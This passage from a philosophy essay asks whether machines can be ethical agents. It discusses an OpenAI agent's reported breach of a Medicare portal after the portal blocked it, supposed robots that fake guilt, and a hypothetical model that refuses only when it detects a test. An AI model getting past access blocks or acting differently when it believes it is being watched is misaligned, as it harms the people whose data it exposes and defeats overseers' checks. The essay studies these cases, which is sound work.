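When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in September, he spoke of the agent almost as if it were a burglar, saying that the portal had blocked it and it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer, if you like". His deputy, Richard Marles, said that it had chosen to "scale the fence", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes a later government media release that referred to "a rogue AI agent". These phrases don't necessarily show that the government saw the agent as a wrongdoer, because "if you like" suggests that Albanese knew he was speaking loosely, and "rogue" can also describe things that can't do wrong, such as waves.

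The government directed its demands at the company. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken far too long to report the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that a parliamentary committee questioned Kwon in Sydney on 6 October, and that its chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". The committee asked why OpenAI had kept quiet and what it would change. Nobody asked the agent these questions, which people put to those they hold answerable.

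OpenAI had told reporters that its models "took actions we did not intend". Air Canada might have based a defence on a statement like that, but Kwon began by apologising on OpenAI's behalf. He said that the breach should not have happened and promised to notify those affected immediately in future. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon's response resembles the kind of answer that Morrison and colleagues think a company must be able to give to be a moral agent, though an apology alone cannot show that OpenAI accepted the complaint as justified.

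On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach. It plans to require AI companies to report such incidents and to set up a regulator that can penalise them. It intends to introduce the legislation in 2027, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Officials will also consider making it a crime for companies to fail to prevent their models from doing serious harm. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said that nobody should be able to claim they did not know the computer was loaded. He was treating the agent like a gun, as a dangerous instrument in the company's hands.

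OpenAI will probably face no penalty for the Medicare breach itself. The agent broke no current law, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, and the police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government could still hold the company answerable in the ordinary sense, by demanding and getting an explanation and an apology.

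It is harder to tell whom the public blamed. The Straits Times cites an August survey in which 44 per cent of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17 per cent as an opportunity. The survey measured worry rather than blame, and it took place before Albanese revealed the breach. OpenAI faced calls for legal action against it, but the people who made them may not be typical of the public. On the outside-in account, the responses of the government and the company count against treating the agent as an ethical agent, but the wider public's response is largely unknown.

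### Applying the account to Robovie

The table applies the outside-in account to Robovie, using Kahn and colleagues' figures. Dix does not say what share of people must see a machine as an ethical agent, so the table uses several thresholds. The students stand in for the relevant community, and anyone who held Robovie accountable to any degree is counted as seeing it as an ethical agent. If all 40 students answered the question, that is 26 students, or 65 per cent. The last column is based on the law instead, assuming that a court would treat Robovie as property and hold the people who built or operated it responsible.

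| Share required | Students needed | If opinion counts | If law counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 21 | Ethical agent | Not an ethical agent |
| Two-thirds | 27 | Not an ethical agent | Not an ethical agent |
| Three-quarters | 30 | Not an ethical agent | Not an ethical agent |
| Everyone | 40 | Not an ethical agent | Not an ethical agent |

Robovie counts as an ethical agent if a simple majority of opinion is enough, but falls one student short if the threshold is two-thirds. A defender of the account would need a reason for choosing one threshold over another. Someone might prefer to count the law instead, arguing that it expresses a society's considered view better than the reactions of students who have just lost $20. The share of students would then affect Robovie's status only if it led a legislature to change the law.

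The result also depends on how much accountability is enough. The 26 include students who held Robovie only a little accountable. If seeing something as an ethical agent means holding it as accountable as a human, the result may change even if a simple majority is enough, because the students on average held Robovie less accountable than a human.

Finally, 40 people are a small sample. If we treat them as a random sample of similar students, the 95 per cent confidence interval (Wilson's method) runs from just under 50 per cent to about 78 per cent, so the true share could fall just short of a majority.

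## Whether a society can be wrong about who is an ethical agent

The outside-in account counts Robovie as an ethical agent if enough of the students blamed it, at least when the account is based on people's actual attitudes. Most of us would still want to know whether the students were right. Critics say that whole societies have been wrong about who is answerable, that manufacturers can manipulate people's attitudes, that the account leaves unclear whose view counts, and that its definition is circular.

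### Pigs and enslaved people

Courts in medieval Europe tried animals. Today, as Dix notes, courts prosecute the owners instead. On the outside-in account, if people really held pigs answerable, pigs were ethical agents and stopped being so when people changed their minds. The change would not have corrected a mistake, though it is natural to think it did, because pigs never understood what anyone accused them of.

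The account has a worse result for people whom a society refuses to recognise. Dix says that since Aristotle, defenders of slavery have often claimed that some group had no soul, or a lesser one, and so was not fully human. In 1537 Pope Paul III forbade the enslavement of Native South Americans in the decree *Sublimis Deus*, after a debate that depended on whether they had souls. That was a question about Native South Americans themselves. If European opinion had determined whether they were ethical agents, slavers could have made their claim true by persuading enough people of it.

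The philosopher Vincent Müller makes this objection in *Is it time for robot rights?* (2021) about "moral status", a term he uses for both moral agents and moral patients. He argues that if believing that robots have moral status is enough to give it to them, it is hard to deny that they lose it when people stop believing. Nobody could then be right or wrong about moral status, and there could be no moral progress. Müller wants people to treat his nice pencils with respect, but this does not give pencils moral status, even in a society that worships them. Similarly, no one would conclude that red-haired women lack moral status because some society thinks so.

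A defender can reply that enslaved people held one another answerable, so they were ethical agents in the eyes of some others. Slaveholders also punished them for theft and disobedience, and may have treated them as answerable while denying that they were. But this reply makes ethical agency depend on luck. A captive whose own community had died out, and whose captors thought of him only as livestock, could still do right and wrong.

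The "would" reading provides a better reply because it depends on how people would judge if they knew the facts and had nothing to gain. A whole society can therefore be wrong. Slaveholders had a great deal to gain, and townspeople would probably have dropped the charges against pigs if they had understood the animals better. But people might know everything about a group and still refuse, out of contempt, to hold its members answerable. A defender of this reading would also have to rule out contempt and explain why it distorts judgement. The obvious explanation is that contempt stops people from responding to abilities the group really has.

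Coeckelbergh thinks that studying how societies have seen women, slaves, animals and machines can help us look more critically at how we see them now. But he also observes that Western culture "emancipated" slaves and women by reasoning that they had the properties that mattered, which is the kind of argument he wants to replace.

### Machines designed to look answerable

People readily see things as agents. Müller cites a 1944 study in which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving around. Nearly all the viewers described the shapes as living beings, mostly as persons. According to *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022), people expect more responsibility from something with more agency, meaning the ability to plan and act. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* discusses how designers can help manage such perceptions, particularly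 where the moral stakes are high. A manufacturer could use the same techniques to mislead people.

Dix imagines a household robot that responds to verbal abuse as if it were hurt. He says the person would feel more responsible whether or not the robot was really hurt. A manufacturer could also make a robot act as if it felt guilty. If the care robot lowered its head after every mistake and said that it should have been more careful, the family might be so touched, or so angry with the robot, that they would never ask why the manufacturer sold a machine that misreads labels.

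The manufacturer would not escape responsibility just because the robot was an agent. Philip Brey's *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors* (2014) describes a theory by Thomas Powers and Deborah Johnson on which even a speed bump is a moral agent, because its designers gave it the function of enforcing a rule. A pothole also slows cars, but only by accident. Powers and Johnson still hold the designers, and anyone else who gave the object its function, responsible for what it does. So the outside-in account does not have to excuse the manufacturer, though the manufacturer might benefit if the public thought otherwise.

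On the "would" reading, tricking people into holding a robot answerable makes it an ethical agent only if they would go on doing so once they knew how it worked. If the family learned that any complaint triggers the same recorded apology, they would probably stop. A manufacturer might also hide a robot's abilities by giving it a flat voice and no face, so that nobody asks whether it deserves to lose its memory, even though it can explain its mistakes and learn from complaints. In both cases, finding out what the robot could do would change the family's minds.

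Learning that somebody had shaped the robot's behaviour would not be enough to show people that they were wrong to see it as an ethical agent. Müller mentions an argument by Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä that robots cannot be responsible because their designers have, in effect, manipulated them. But parents also shape their children's behaviour when they teach them to apologise. The recorded apology is a problem because the robot would give it for anything, including mistakes it had not made.

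A machine could also deceive people on its own initiative. In the film *Ex Machina*, which Dix discusses, an android named Ava pretends to love Caleb, the man testing her, and her maker takes the deception as evidence of complex emotional understanding. Similarly, a care robot that decided by itself to fake guilt would need to understand what guilt means to the family, so it would have a better claim to be an ethical agent than a robot whose manufacturer had faked the guilt.

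### Whose view counts

In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), the philosopher John Searle distinguishes *brute facts*, such as the distance from the earth to the sun, from *institutional facts*, such as a piece of paper being a twenty-dollar bill. Only institutional facts need human institutions to exist, and they come from rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C". A defender of the outside-in account could likewise say that a robot counts as an ethical agent on a particular ward.

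This does not help when people disagree about which context matters. In a 2003 exchange with Searle, also called *The Construction of Social Reality*, Barry Smith objected to the formula on the grounds that contested property rights have no uniquely defined context. If two governments claim the same valley and recognise different owners, the formula does not determine who owns it. The care robot's case could be just as contested if the patient's daughter blames the robot and the manufacturer insists that it malfunctioned.

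The defender could say that the robot is an ethical agent for the daughter but not for the manufacturer. Smit, Buekens and du Plessis, in *Cigarettes, Dollars and Bitcoins*, consider a similar answer about bitcoin, that it is money only among those who count it as money. They find this unsatisfactory because people who argue about bitcoin think they disagree about something substantial. The daughter and the manufacturer also think their disagreement is substantial, but if each were right in their own context, they would have nothing to argue about.

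Smit and colleagues instead look for a characteristic that explains why undisputed kinds of money are money. They conclude that people typically acquire money because trading is easier when everyone uses the same thing. Bitcoin was not yet money by this test when they wrote, because most people traded it as an investment. People could be wrong about whether bitcoin is money, since those who use money may have false beliefs about what they are doing. According to *Money on My Mind* (2025), philosophers still disagree about whether something is money because of what it does or because a society recognises it as money. So even money may depend less on opinion than the outside-in account requires.

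A better reply is that people are always answerable *to* someone. A nurse is answerable to her patient and to the ward sister, but not to a stranger on the bus. The robot might likewise be answerable to the daughter but not to the manufacturer, and the view that counts would be the view of the person it harmed. But someone can be answerable to a person who never holds them answerable. A nurse who gives an unconscious patient the wrong drug owes him an explanation even if he never finds out.

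### Substituting the definition into itself

The outside-in definition uses the term "ethical agent" to explain what an ethical agent is. We can see the problem by replacing the term, wherever it appears in the explanation, with what the definition says it means:

1. A robot is an ethical agent when others see it as *an ethical agent*.
2. A robot is an ethical agent when others see it as *something that others see as an ethical agent*.
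3. A robot is an ethical agent when others see it as *something that others see as something that others see as an ethical agent*.

However often we replace "ethical agent" with its definition, the term is still there at the end. A nurse who wanted to know what to look for in the robot would learn only to look for whatever other people see in it, and they would be in the same position. They would be like committee members who have all agreed to vote for whichever candidate the others choose.

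One might object that we can't swap words like this when describing how people see things. Searle makes a similar point about "counts as". Dollar bills count as money in the United States, and money may be the root of all evil, but it does not follow that dollar bills count as the root of all evil there. Similarly, the townspeople could have seen the pig as an ethical agent without thinking about anyone else's opinion of it. But then they had some other idea of what an ethical agent is, which the definition leaves out.

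Searle's account of money has the same problem, since it implies that something is money if people count it as money. Times Higher Education's *To know for a fact*, a review of his book, says he is very sensitive to the charge that his theory leads to a vicious regress or circle. He thinks this is unavoidable if *all* facts depend on observers. Smit and colleagues explain that he thinks we can define money through other institutional ideas, such as exchange and the payment of debts. These ideas are just as institutional, but they at least tell us what people do with money.

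We can repair the outside-in definition in a similar way by replacing "see it as an ethical agent" with "hold it answerable":

- A robot is an ethical agent when others hold it answerable.

The others then expect something of the robot and blame it if it falls short. This explanation no longer contains the term "ethical agent", so there is nothing left to replace with a definition.

The repair works only if the new words don't already assume the idea of an ethical agent. If "blaming" the robot meant judging that an ethical agent had done wrong, the definition would be circular again, so we have to describe blame through responses such as resentment and the demand for an explanation. "Expect" raises the same problem. Brey points out that when we expect people to behave morally, we mean that they are obliged to, not that we predict they will. If only ethical agents can have obligations, then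 expecting something of the robot in this sense already means seeing it as an ethical agent. To avoid this, we can say that the daughter demands care from the robot and resents the robot when she does not get it. She can do both without any theory of who has obligations.

The reflexive definition has the same fault, and it grows faster:

1. A robot is an ethical agent when it believes that others see it as *an ethical agent*.
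2. A robot is an ethical agent when it believes that others see it as *something that believes that others see it as an ethical agent*.

Each substitution adds two layers of thoughts about thoughts, compared with one in the outside-in definition. The same repair works here. With it, the robot has to understand demands and blame but doesn't need the concept of an ethical agent.

The repaired outside-in definition is clear, but it could still be false. Under it, the pig still counts as an ethical agent if the townspeople did hold it answerable. The repair also shows a difference between blame and money. "Because everyone else does" is a good answer if someone asks a shopkeeper why she accepts a banknote, but a bad one if someone asks the daughter why she blames the robot. She would more likely say that it should have known better, which is a claim about the robot, not about other people's attitudes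 to it.

### The case for the capacity account

The capacity account can explain all of this. The pig was never an ethical agent, because it could not understand what it was doing. Enslaved people could understand what they were doing, so they were always ethical agents. A manufacturer can change how a robot looks without giving it any new capacities. When the daughter and the manufacturer disagree, at least one of them is wrong. The definition also avoids circularity, because it does not mention anyone's opinion.

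Kenneth Einar Himma's *Artificial agency consciousness and the criteria for moral agency* describes two capacities that philosophers generally think are each necessary, and together sufficient, for moral agency. One is the capacity to choose freely, which requires at least that the agent directly cause its own actions. If someone injects a man with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry, he has not freely chosen to lash out.

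The other is knowledge of right and wrong, which involves several abilities. Applied to the care robot, they would look roughly like this:

- *Moral concepts.* The robot has an adequate grasp of ideas such as "wrong" and "permissible", and does not just attach the words to certain outputs.
- *Basic principles.* It grasps, for example, that it is wrong to harm people intentionally who have done nothing to deserve it.
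- *Relevance.* It can tell which facts bring a principle into play. A patient's allergy matters when it chooses a drug, and the colour of her blanket does not.
- *Application.* It gets the clearest cases right, and knows that poisoning a patient is murder.

Himma thinks it reasonable to suppose that both capacities require consciousness. He argues that it is rational to praise, blame, reward or punish only something that can feel states such as pride and shame. This is the weakest part of his case. It is plausible for punishment, which seems pointless if nobody suffers it, but less plausible for the demand for reasons, because the daughter could get a true explanation and a better procedure from a robot that felt nothing.

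On Brey's "standard conception", a moral agent can reason, judge and act with reference to right and wrong, others expect it to meet moral standards, and it is responsible and accountable for what it does. The second feature is the closest to the outside-in account, but it depends partly on the agent's capacities. Brey says that we expect people to behave morally partly because we know that they can, and that we hold them responsible *because* they have the capacity and we have the expectation. Accountability also requires a community with shared standards.

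The capacity account also needs to explain why people blame machines that lack these capacities. In *Just an Artifact*, Bryson and Kime trace exaggerated hopes and fears about AI to cultures that have not yet adjusted to language and reasoning no longer being uniquely human. For most of history, anything that could talk and reason was a person, so people could safely treat speech as a sign of everything else that persons have, but now something can talk without having the rest. This explains well how a whole society could blame machines by mistake. But Bryson and Kime accept that machines can reason, and reasoning is part of what Himma and Brey require, so anyone who wants to show that blaming a machine is a mistake has to say which capacity it still lacks.

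### Knowing what a machine has

Coeckelbergh says the capacity account relies on two claims, that this robot has a certain property and that anything with that property has a certain moral status. He doubts that anyone can prove the first claim when the property is consciousness. He thinks we can't be sure of the second either, because there is no "Book of Values" in which to look it up. Müller quotes David Gunkel, who concludes that an entity's social and moral status can depend on how we decide to respond when we face it, rather than on what it essentially is.

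Müller agrees that we have no proper scientific test for consciousness or free will, but he denies that this leaves the matter up to us. We cannot be absolutely certain that trees feel nothing, but we do not treat them as if they had feelings. We can instead base our best theory on how a thing behaves and how it works inside. Coeckelbergh's doubt about the second claim also applies to his own approach, since there is no Book of Values in which we could look up whether status depends on relations.

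John Danaher argues that behaviour is enough evidence of moral status, so if a robot behaves roughly like something that people widely agree has significant moral status, it is right to give the robot the same status. He calls this view *ethical behaviourism* and compares it to the Turing test. His argument concerns moral patients, but we can adapt it to moral agents. If a robot consistently behaves like people whom everyone agrees to be answerable, it is right to hold the robot answerable too. The robot would have to recognise fair complaints, reject unfair ones and change its conduct, over a long time and in situations its designers had not prepared it for.

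Müller's reply to the original argument, that having good grounds to believe something does not make it true, also applies to the adapted version. Danaher gives people a reason to treat the robot as an ethical agent, but they could still be wrong, so someone who holds the capacity account could accept his argument as a standard of proof. We might also want more evidence that a robot is an ethical agent than Danaher asks for in the case of moral patients. Blaming a robot that cannot answer may leave the family without an explanation from anyone, whereas being kind to a robot that cannot suffer only wastes some kindness.

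### What acceptance can create

Searle's theory supports the outside-in account in a different way, because it shows that people can create a status by accepting it. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, Searle says a banknote has a *status function*, one it can perform only because people collectively accept that it has a certain status.

Some responsibilities depend on such acceptance. A nurse has to answer the call bell because the hospital gave her that job and everyone recognises it. In an abstract in the journal issue *Making the Social World* (2012), Searle adds that institutions work by creating reasons for action that do not depend on what people want, so the nurse has a reason to answer the bell even when she would rather not.

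If the hospital gave the care robot the same job and everyone accepted the arrangement, the robot would have a reason to answer the bell only if it could recognise something as a reason. An infusion pump appointed as a nurse would have the title but no reason to answer the bell. Acceptance can therefore add to what an agent is answerable for, but it does not seem able to make something answerable in the first place.

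### When blame is fitting

On the "fitting" reading, a robot is an ethical agent when it is appropriate to hold it answerable. This reading seems to avoid all four objections. Blame can be inappropriate even if a whole society joins in, and a manufacturer's tricks can tempt people to blame a robot without making the blame fitting. People who disagree about the robot can be right or wrong. Defining an ethical agent in terms of holding it answerable also removes the circularity.

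But something has to make the blame fitting, and if it is only the robot's relations with the people around it, such as the nurses' trust, the earlier objections return. Slaveholders who never trusted the people they enslaved would have made it inappropriate to hold those people answerable. A manufacturer could make blame fitting by designing a robot that wins trust it does not deserve. If the nurses trusted the robot but the doctors did not, we would again have to ask whose trust counted. We could say that only *deserved* trust matters, but a robot presumably deserves trust because of what it can do.

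The "fitting" reading therefore works only if it requires the agent to have certain abilities, and to that extent it becomes a capacity account. It can still keep part of the idea that ethical agency depends on others, because our practices may explain why those abilities matter. Perhaps nothing would be answerable if nobody ever made demands of anyone, but a society can still be wrong about who is able to answer those demands. Similarly, nothing would be poisonous if there were no living bodies to harm, but a whole village can be wrong about whether a mushroom is poisonous. Himma argues in this direction when he asks what a being must be like for praise and blame to be rational responses to it.

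An agent's relations with others also affect how much it has to answer for. If the care robot has the necessary abilities, and the nurses let it choose drugs without supervision, it has more to answer for than if they had only asked it to carry the tray.

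## What artificial systems can model of how they are judged

To be an ethical agent on the reflexive account, the care robot would have to predict how people will judge its acts, recognise that they hold it answerable, and care that they do. Engineers have built parts of such a machine, mostly for other purposes. These include robots that predict what someone else is about to do, a card-game program that calculates "regret" for bad moves, and agents that lose points for letting a partner down. Names such as "regret" and "guilt" can make these machines sound more advanced than they are.

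### Robots that simulate before they act

Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, explains how his robots look ahead. Each robot carries a simulation of itself and its surroundings, and repeats the same loop:

1. The robot's controller lists the actions it could take next, such as turning left or stopping.
2. A tracker supplies the positions of everything nearby, and the simulation starts from there.
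3. The simulation tries each action in turn and predicts what would happen to the robot and to the others around it.
4. The robot evaluates each predicted outcome, for example by whether anyone would come to harm.
5. Once it has tested every action, it recommends some or rules others out, and the controller acts.

In one experiment, a robot had to get down a corridor past five others that simply moved about and avoided obstacles. It predicted that each would keep the same direction and speed unless something was in the way, and it updated these predictions every half second. It travelled a little further than a robot that only reacted, but the others no longer came within its safety distance.

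This loop does not model how others see the robot. Winfield tested two robots with the same loop by sending them towards each other. In four runs out of five they passed smoothly. In the remaining run, each predicted that the other would go straight on, so they turned into each other's path and kept getting in each other's way, as people sometimes do on a pavement. A person might resolve this by thinking "she expects me to go left", but neither robot could, because each modelled the other as a moving body with no expectations.

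Another of Winfield's robots tries to keep a second robot, which stands in for a human, out of danger. It can call out "danger!", and if the second robot replies that it has understood, the first stops classing it as irresponsible and lets it walk on. The first robot therefore records whether the second is responsible, but not whether anyone considers the first robot itself responsible.

Winfield's robots can also infer goals. One robot watched another travel to a place and then imitated it. If the other robot had made a detour when the direct way was open, the watcher treated the detour as part of the goal and copied it. If an obstacle had blocked the direct way, the watcher ignored the detour and went straight there. People draw the same distinction when they judge one another, for example when they excuse a nurse who is late because a corridor was closed. But the robot applied the distinction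 only to the other robot's route and did not model how its own route would look to others.

Winfield also describes an experiment by the roboticists Gray and Breazeal that comes closer to what Dix has in mind. Their robot simulates its possible actions and how a person is likely to perceive them, then chooses actions that give the person a false idea of what it is doing. The robot's choice therefore depends on how it expects to be seen, but it predicts only what the person will think it is doing, not whether they will think it is doing wrong. To predict blame, it would also need a model of what people object to.

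Winfield proposes, so far only as a thought experiment, that a care robot could explain its actions to an elderly person. If she asked why it had just moved, it would run its recent actions through the simulation again and describe the result, perhaps saying that it had turned left to avoid bumping into her. This explanation would be better than one that only repeated the reason she already assumed, because it would come from the robot's own record. But the robot could answer an angry complaint exactly as it answered an idle question. Winfield says his robots neither have nor model feelings, so they could not represent her as resenting what they did.

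### Regret in a card game

Dix claimed, based on an early version of his model, that regret made a program learn a card game five to ten times faster. *Regret from cognition to code*, by Dix and Kefalidou, reports more thorough tests in which learning was three to ten times faster, though only about 2.5 times faster in some settings.

The game is a tiny version of pontoon with cards from 1 to 3. The program and a banker get one card each, and each may take one more. The higher total wins, but a player who goes over 4 loses. The banker wins ties. A win scores 10 and a loss −10.

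After each round, the program works out the best score it could have had. It can do this because the game deals the extra card even to a player who declines it. Regret is the difference between that best score and the actual one. Suppose the program keeps a 2 and loses to the banker's 3:

- If the card it declined was a 2, taking it would have made 4 and won. Its regret is 10 − (−10) = 20.
- If the card it declined was a 3, taking it would have made 5 and lost as well. Its regret is −10 − (−10) = 0.

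The program counts a loss as worse when its regret is high, so it learns most from near misses. After 10,000 rounds in a typical setting, the program had covered 95.3 per cent of the distance from the worst possible strategy to the best with regret, compared with 90.8 per cent without it. Regret helped in every setting Dix and Kefalidou tried, but they tried it in only one very simple game.

This does not depend on anyone else's opinion, and economists define regret in the same way. *Regret in Games* (Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Lin, 2026) defines it as the gap between what a player gets and what he believes he would have got by choosing differently. If the care robot's score depended on patients' health, it might regret not having checked the wristband, but it might also regret having taken the slower lift, and it would have no way to tell that the first was a wrong and the second only a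 waste of its own time.

Dix accepts that this regret was not social. To model shame similarly, engineers would have to replace the missed winnings with something that depends on other people.

### Guilt about a partner's loss

A designer can make an agent lose points when its choices hurt someone else. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) tried to set the size of this penalty using human data. They used records of 40 people who chose between a safe payment and a gamble, sometimes for themselves alone and sometimes for a partner as well. When a gamble turned out badly for the partner, people's happiness seemed to drop further if they had made the choice themselves than if the partner had. Mehta and Shah used this difference, 1.118, as the weight of the penalty. They acknowledge that the difference was far from statistically significant, so it may have been due to chance.

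Under their rule, an agent that chooses the gamble loses 1.118 points for every point by which its partner's result falls below the gamble's average. If a gamble yields either 20 or nothing, with an average of 10, the agent loses 11.18 points when its partner gets nothing. Agents trained with this penalty took the safe option 46 per cent of the time, close to the 48 per cent for people. Agents with no penalty took it 10 per cent of the time, and agents that lost exactly 1 point per point of shortfall took it 40 per cent of the time. Mehta and Shah trained each version only once, so the smaller differences may not mean much.

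The penalty represents harm to the partner but not the partner's opinion of the agent, so it is the same whether the partner is furious, forgives the agent or has not noticed.

The same is true of the proposal in *AI and the Sense of Self* (Srinivasa and Deshmukh, 2022). Its agent counts part of another's payoff as its own, as parents identify with their children. This can make cooperation the better choice even in a game where each player would otherwise gain by betraying the other. This agent resembles the care robot that looks after the patient carefully but cares only about her health. *AI and the Sense of Self* also observes that shaming can deter a person, whereas machines have responded to it at most as one more reward signal.

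### Guilt about what a partner expected

Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, built a kind of guilt that depends on the other's view of the agent. Their agents play Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters each choose between stag and hare. In one version, both get 40 if they hunt stag together and 20 if they both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets nothing and the other gets 30. Hunting hare is safer because it guarantees at least 20.

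Each agent estimates how likely its partner is to hunt stag and how confident the partner is that the agent itself will. From these, the agent works out what payoff its partner expects. If the partner ends up with less, the agent loses the shortfall multiplied by a guilt weight.

Suppose the agent thinks that its partner is 50 per cent likely to hunt stag, and that the partner is 80 per cent confident that the agent will. The agent calculates its partner's expected payoff like this:

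- Both hunt stag: 0.5 × 0.8 × 40 = 16
- Only the partner hunts stag: 0.5 × 0.2 × 0 = 0
- Only the agent hunts stag: 0.5 × 0.8 × 30 = 12
- Both hunt hare: 0.5 × 0.2 × 20 = 2

The total is 30. With a guilt weight of 3, the agent's rewards are:

| Agent hunts | Partner hunts | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff | Shortfall from 30 | Agent's reward after guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag | Stag | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
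| Hare | Stag | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 − 90 = −60 |
| Stag | Hare | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Hare | Hare | 20 | 20 | 10 | 20 − 30 = −10 |

Without guilt, the agent should hunt hare if it expects its partner to do so, since 20 is better than nothing. Guilt makes hunting stag the better choice whatever its partner does.

If the agent instead thinks its partner is only 20 per cent confident in it, the same calculation gives the partner an expected payoff of 15. If both hunt hare, the partner gets 20, which is more than he expected, so the agent feels no guilt and hare is again the better reply to hare. Only the agent's estimate of how its partner sees it has changed. Unlike the penalty that Mehta and Shah used, this guilt penalty involves second-order theory of mind.

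Nguyen and colleagues compared these agents with others that had the same guilt but never updated their estimate of what the partner expected of them. The agents that updated this estimate cooperated more, especially when both players began with little inclination to hunt stag.

These agents still do not recognise that anyone holds them answerable. The partner predicts that the agent will hunt stag but does not demand it, and has no way to complain if it doesn't. The agent estimates the partner's confidence from its own past choices, which the game reveals to both players. A care robot built like this would assume that the nurses trusted it less after a mistake, but it would learn nothing more from their scolding. It would also register just as much guilt if it had let a patient down because a fire door was locked, since its rule for guilt does not account for excuses.

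### Reputation and shame

People's behaviour often depends on whether others can tell who did what. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had groups of people play Clean Up, a game in which players have to maintain something that benefits everyone. The groups succeeded when players could identify one another and keep track of reputations, and failed when everyone was anonymous. Learning agents with a model of reputation showed the same difference, and they also solved the problem by taking turns. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021) describes agents for which a good reputation is rewarding in itself. This reward made them contribute more, and the group did better.

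These agents behave rather like the five-year-olds who stole less when another child was watching, but not necessarily for the same reasons. A reputation can be just a running tally of what each player has contributed, and an agent can learn to keep its tally high without representing anyone as having an opinion of it.

Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016), in *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, propose giving robots shame. They start from four basic emotional states. Hope is the expectation of something good and fear the expectation of something bad, while frustration and relief follow when the expected thing does not happen. Shame is the social counterpart of fear, an expectation of punishment such as contempt or ridicule, and pride is an expectation of praise. The robot would learn what to expect partly by watching others. If it saw one person hit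 another, it should work out who was responsible, feel something like anger or compassion, and reproach the attacker.

A robot like this would predict disapproval and try to avoid it, so it would have at least a simple form of concern. But it could fear the ward sister's contempt the way it feared falling down the stairs. If nobody noticed its mistake, its shame would presumably turn into relief, whereas a nurse who felt shame in the fuller sense would still mind the mistake itself. Reproach is the more promising part of the proposal, because a robot that could hold other people responsible and recognize unfair reproaches would have much of what it needed to understand why they might reproach it.

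Balkenius and colleagues want to base these emotions on the robot's "physiology", including simulated hormones. That may be difficult for now, since Prescott and colleagues report little research on robots that sense their own internal state. Robots also have far fewer internal processes than animals do, with no breathing or digestion to regulate. This is an obstacle only if concern has to come from a body. The guilty hunters in Stag Hunt have no body, but the expectations of others still influence what they do.

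### Testing a language model

Language models such as ChatGPT learn by predicting text, and much of what people write is about blaming, excusing and forgiving one another. A language model may therefore be able to describe the daughter's complaint in detail and list the excuses she might accept. None of the agents above could represent an excuse at all. It is harder to tell how much the language model understands and how much it repeats familiar patterns.

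A short story can test for second-order theory of mind. A nurse puts some tablets in a drawer and leaves the room. A porter moves them to a cupboard without noticing that the nurse is watching through the window. Where does the porter think the nurse will look for the tablets? The right answer is the drawer, even though the nurse knows they are in the cupboard.

A model might get this right because its training data included many similar stories, so a tester should also change the details. If the porter sees the nurse at the window and waves to her, the right answer becomes the cupboard. A model that still answers "the drawer" was repeating the usual plot instead of working out what the porter thinks. Even when a model gets every version right, the question has told it which belief to consider. In a real conversation, it would have to notice without being asked that a user's short replies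 mean she thinks it has been careless.

The porter and the nurse are also characters in a story, whereas the reflexive account concerns how the machine itself is seen. A more direct test would have a model answer a series of questions and predict whether the person will accept each answer, complain or ask for a reason. The tester would then compare the predictions with what people did. Success would show that the model can predict reactions to its own answers. To test for recognition as well, the tester could give the model good excuses for some of its mistakes, such as a misleading document, and see whether it expects people to blame it less once they know about the excuse. The model should expect this only where the excuse is relevant.

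A model may also detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour. Suppose a model refuses to falsify a medical record when the hospital in the request has an obviously invented name, but agrees when the request looks real. One explanation is that it has inferred that somebody is checking and what that person would disapprove of. That would be good evidence that it models an observer, but not that it accepts the observer's standard, because an agent that thought falsifying records was wrong would also refuse when it believed nobody was checking.

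A model that refuses whether or not the situation looks like a test may accept the standard, or it may treat every situation as a possible test. A tester would need independent evidence of how the model interpreted the situation to tell which. If the model's behaviour does differ between the two cases, a simpler explanation may be that it learned to respond cautiously to text that resembles a test, without representing a tester at all.

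What people write about AI may also influence a model, because it can end up in the model's training text. If a model comes to behave like the machines in that text, it will have taken its character partly from other people's descriptions, which is roughly how Dix thinks humans acquired a self. Researchers could test this by training two otherwise identical models, one with stories about treacherous machines and one without, and comparing how they behave. A difference would show that the stories had shaped the model, but not that the model knew people thought of it in that way. A boy whose family always calls him clumsy may become clumsier, but he can also realise that they think him clumsy and object that they are wrong. To meet the reflexive conditions, a model would likewise have to be able to treat the description as somebody's opinion of it and compare it with what it actually does.

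### The built systems compared

The table applies the three conditions to systems that engineers have built. "Partly met" means a system has something of the required kind, but it doesn't concern being held answerable. For example, Gray and Breazeal's robot predicts what a person will think it is doing, but not whether she will blame it. The table leaves out the robot that Balkenius and colleagues propose. It also leaves out language models because they differ too much from one another to share an entry.

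| System | Prediction | Recognition | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winfield's robots | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Gray and Breazeal's robot | Partly met | Not shown | Not shown |
| Dix and Kefalidou's regretful card player | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Mehta and Shah's guilty gamblers | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Nguyen and colleagues' guilty hunters | Partly met | Not shown | Partly met |
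| Hughes and colleagues' reputation seekers | Not shown | Not shown | Partly met |

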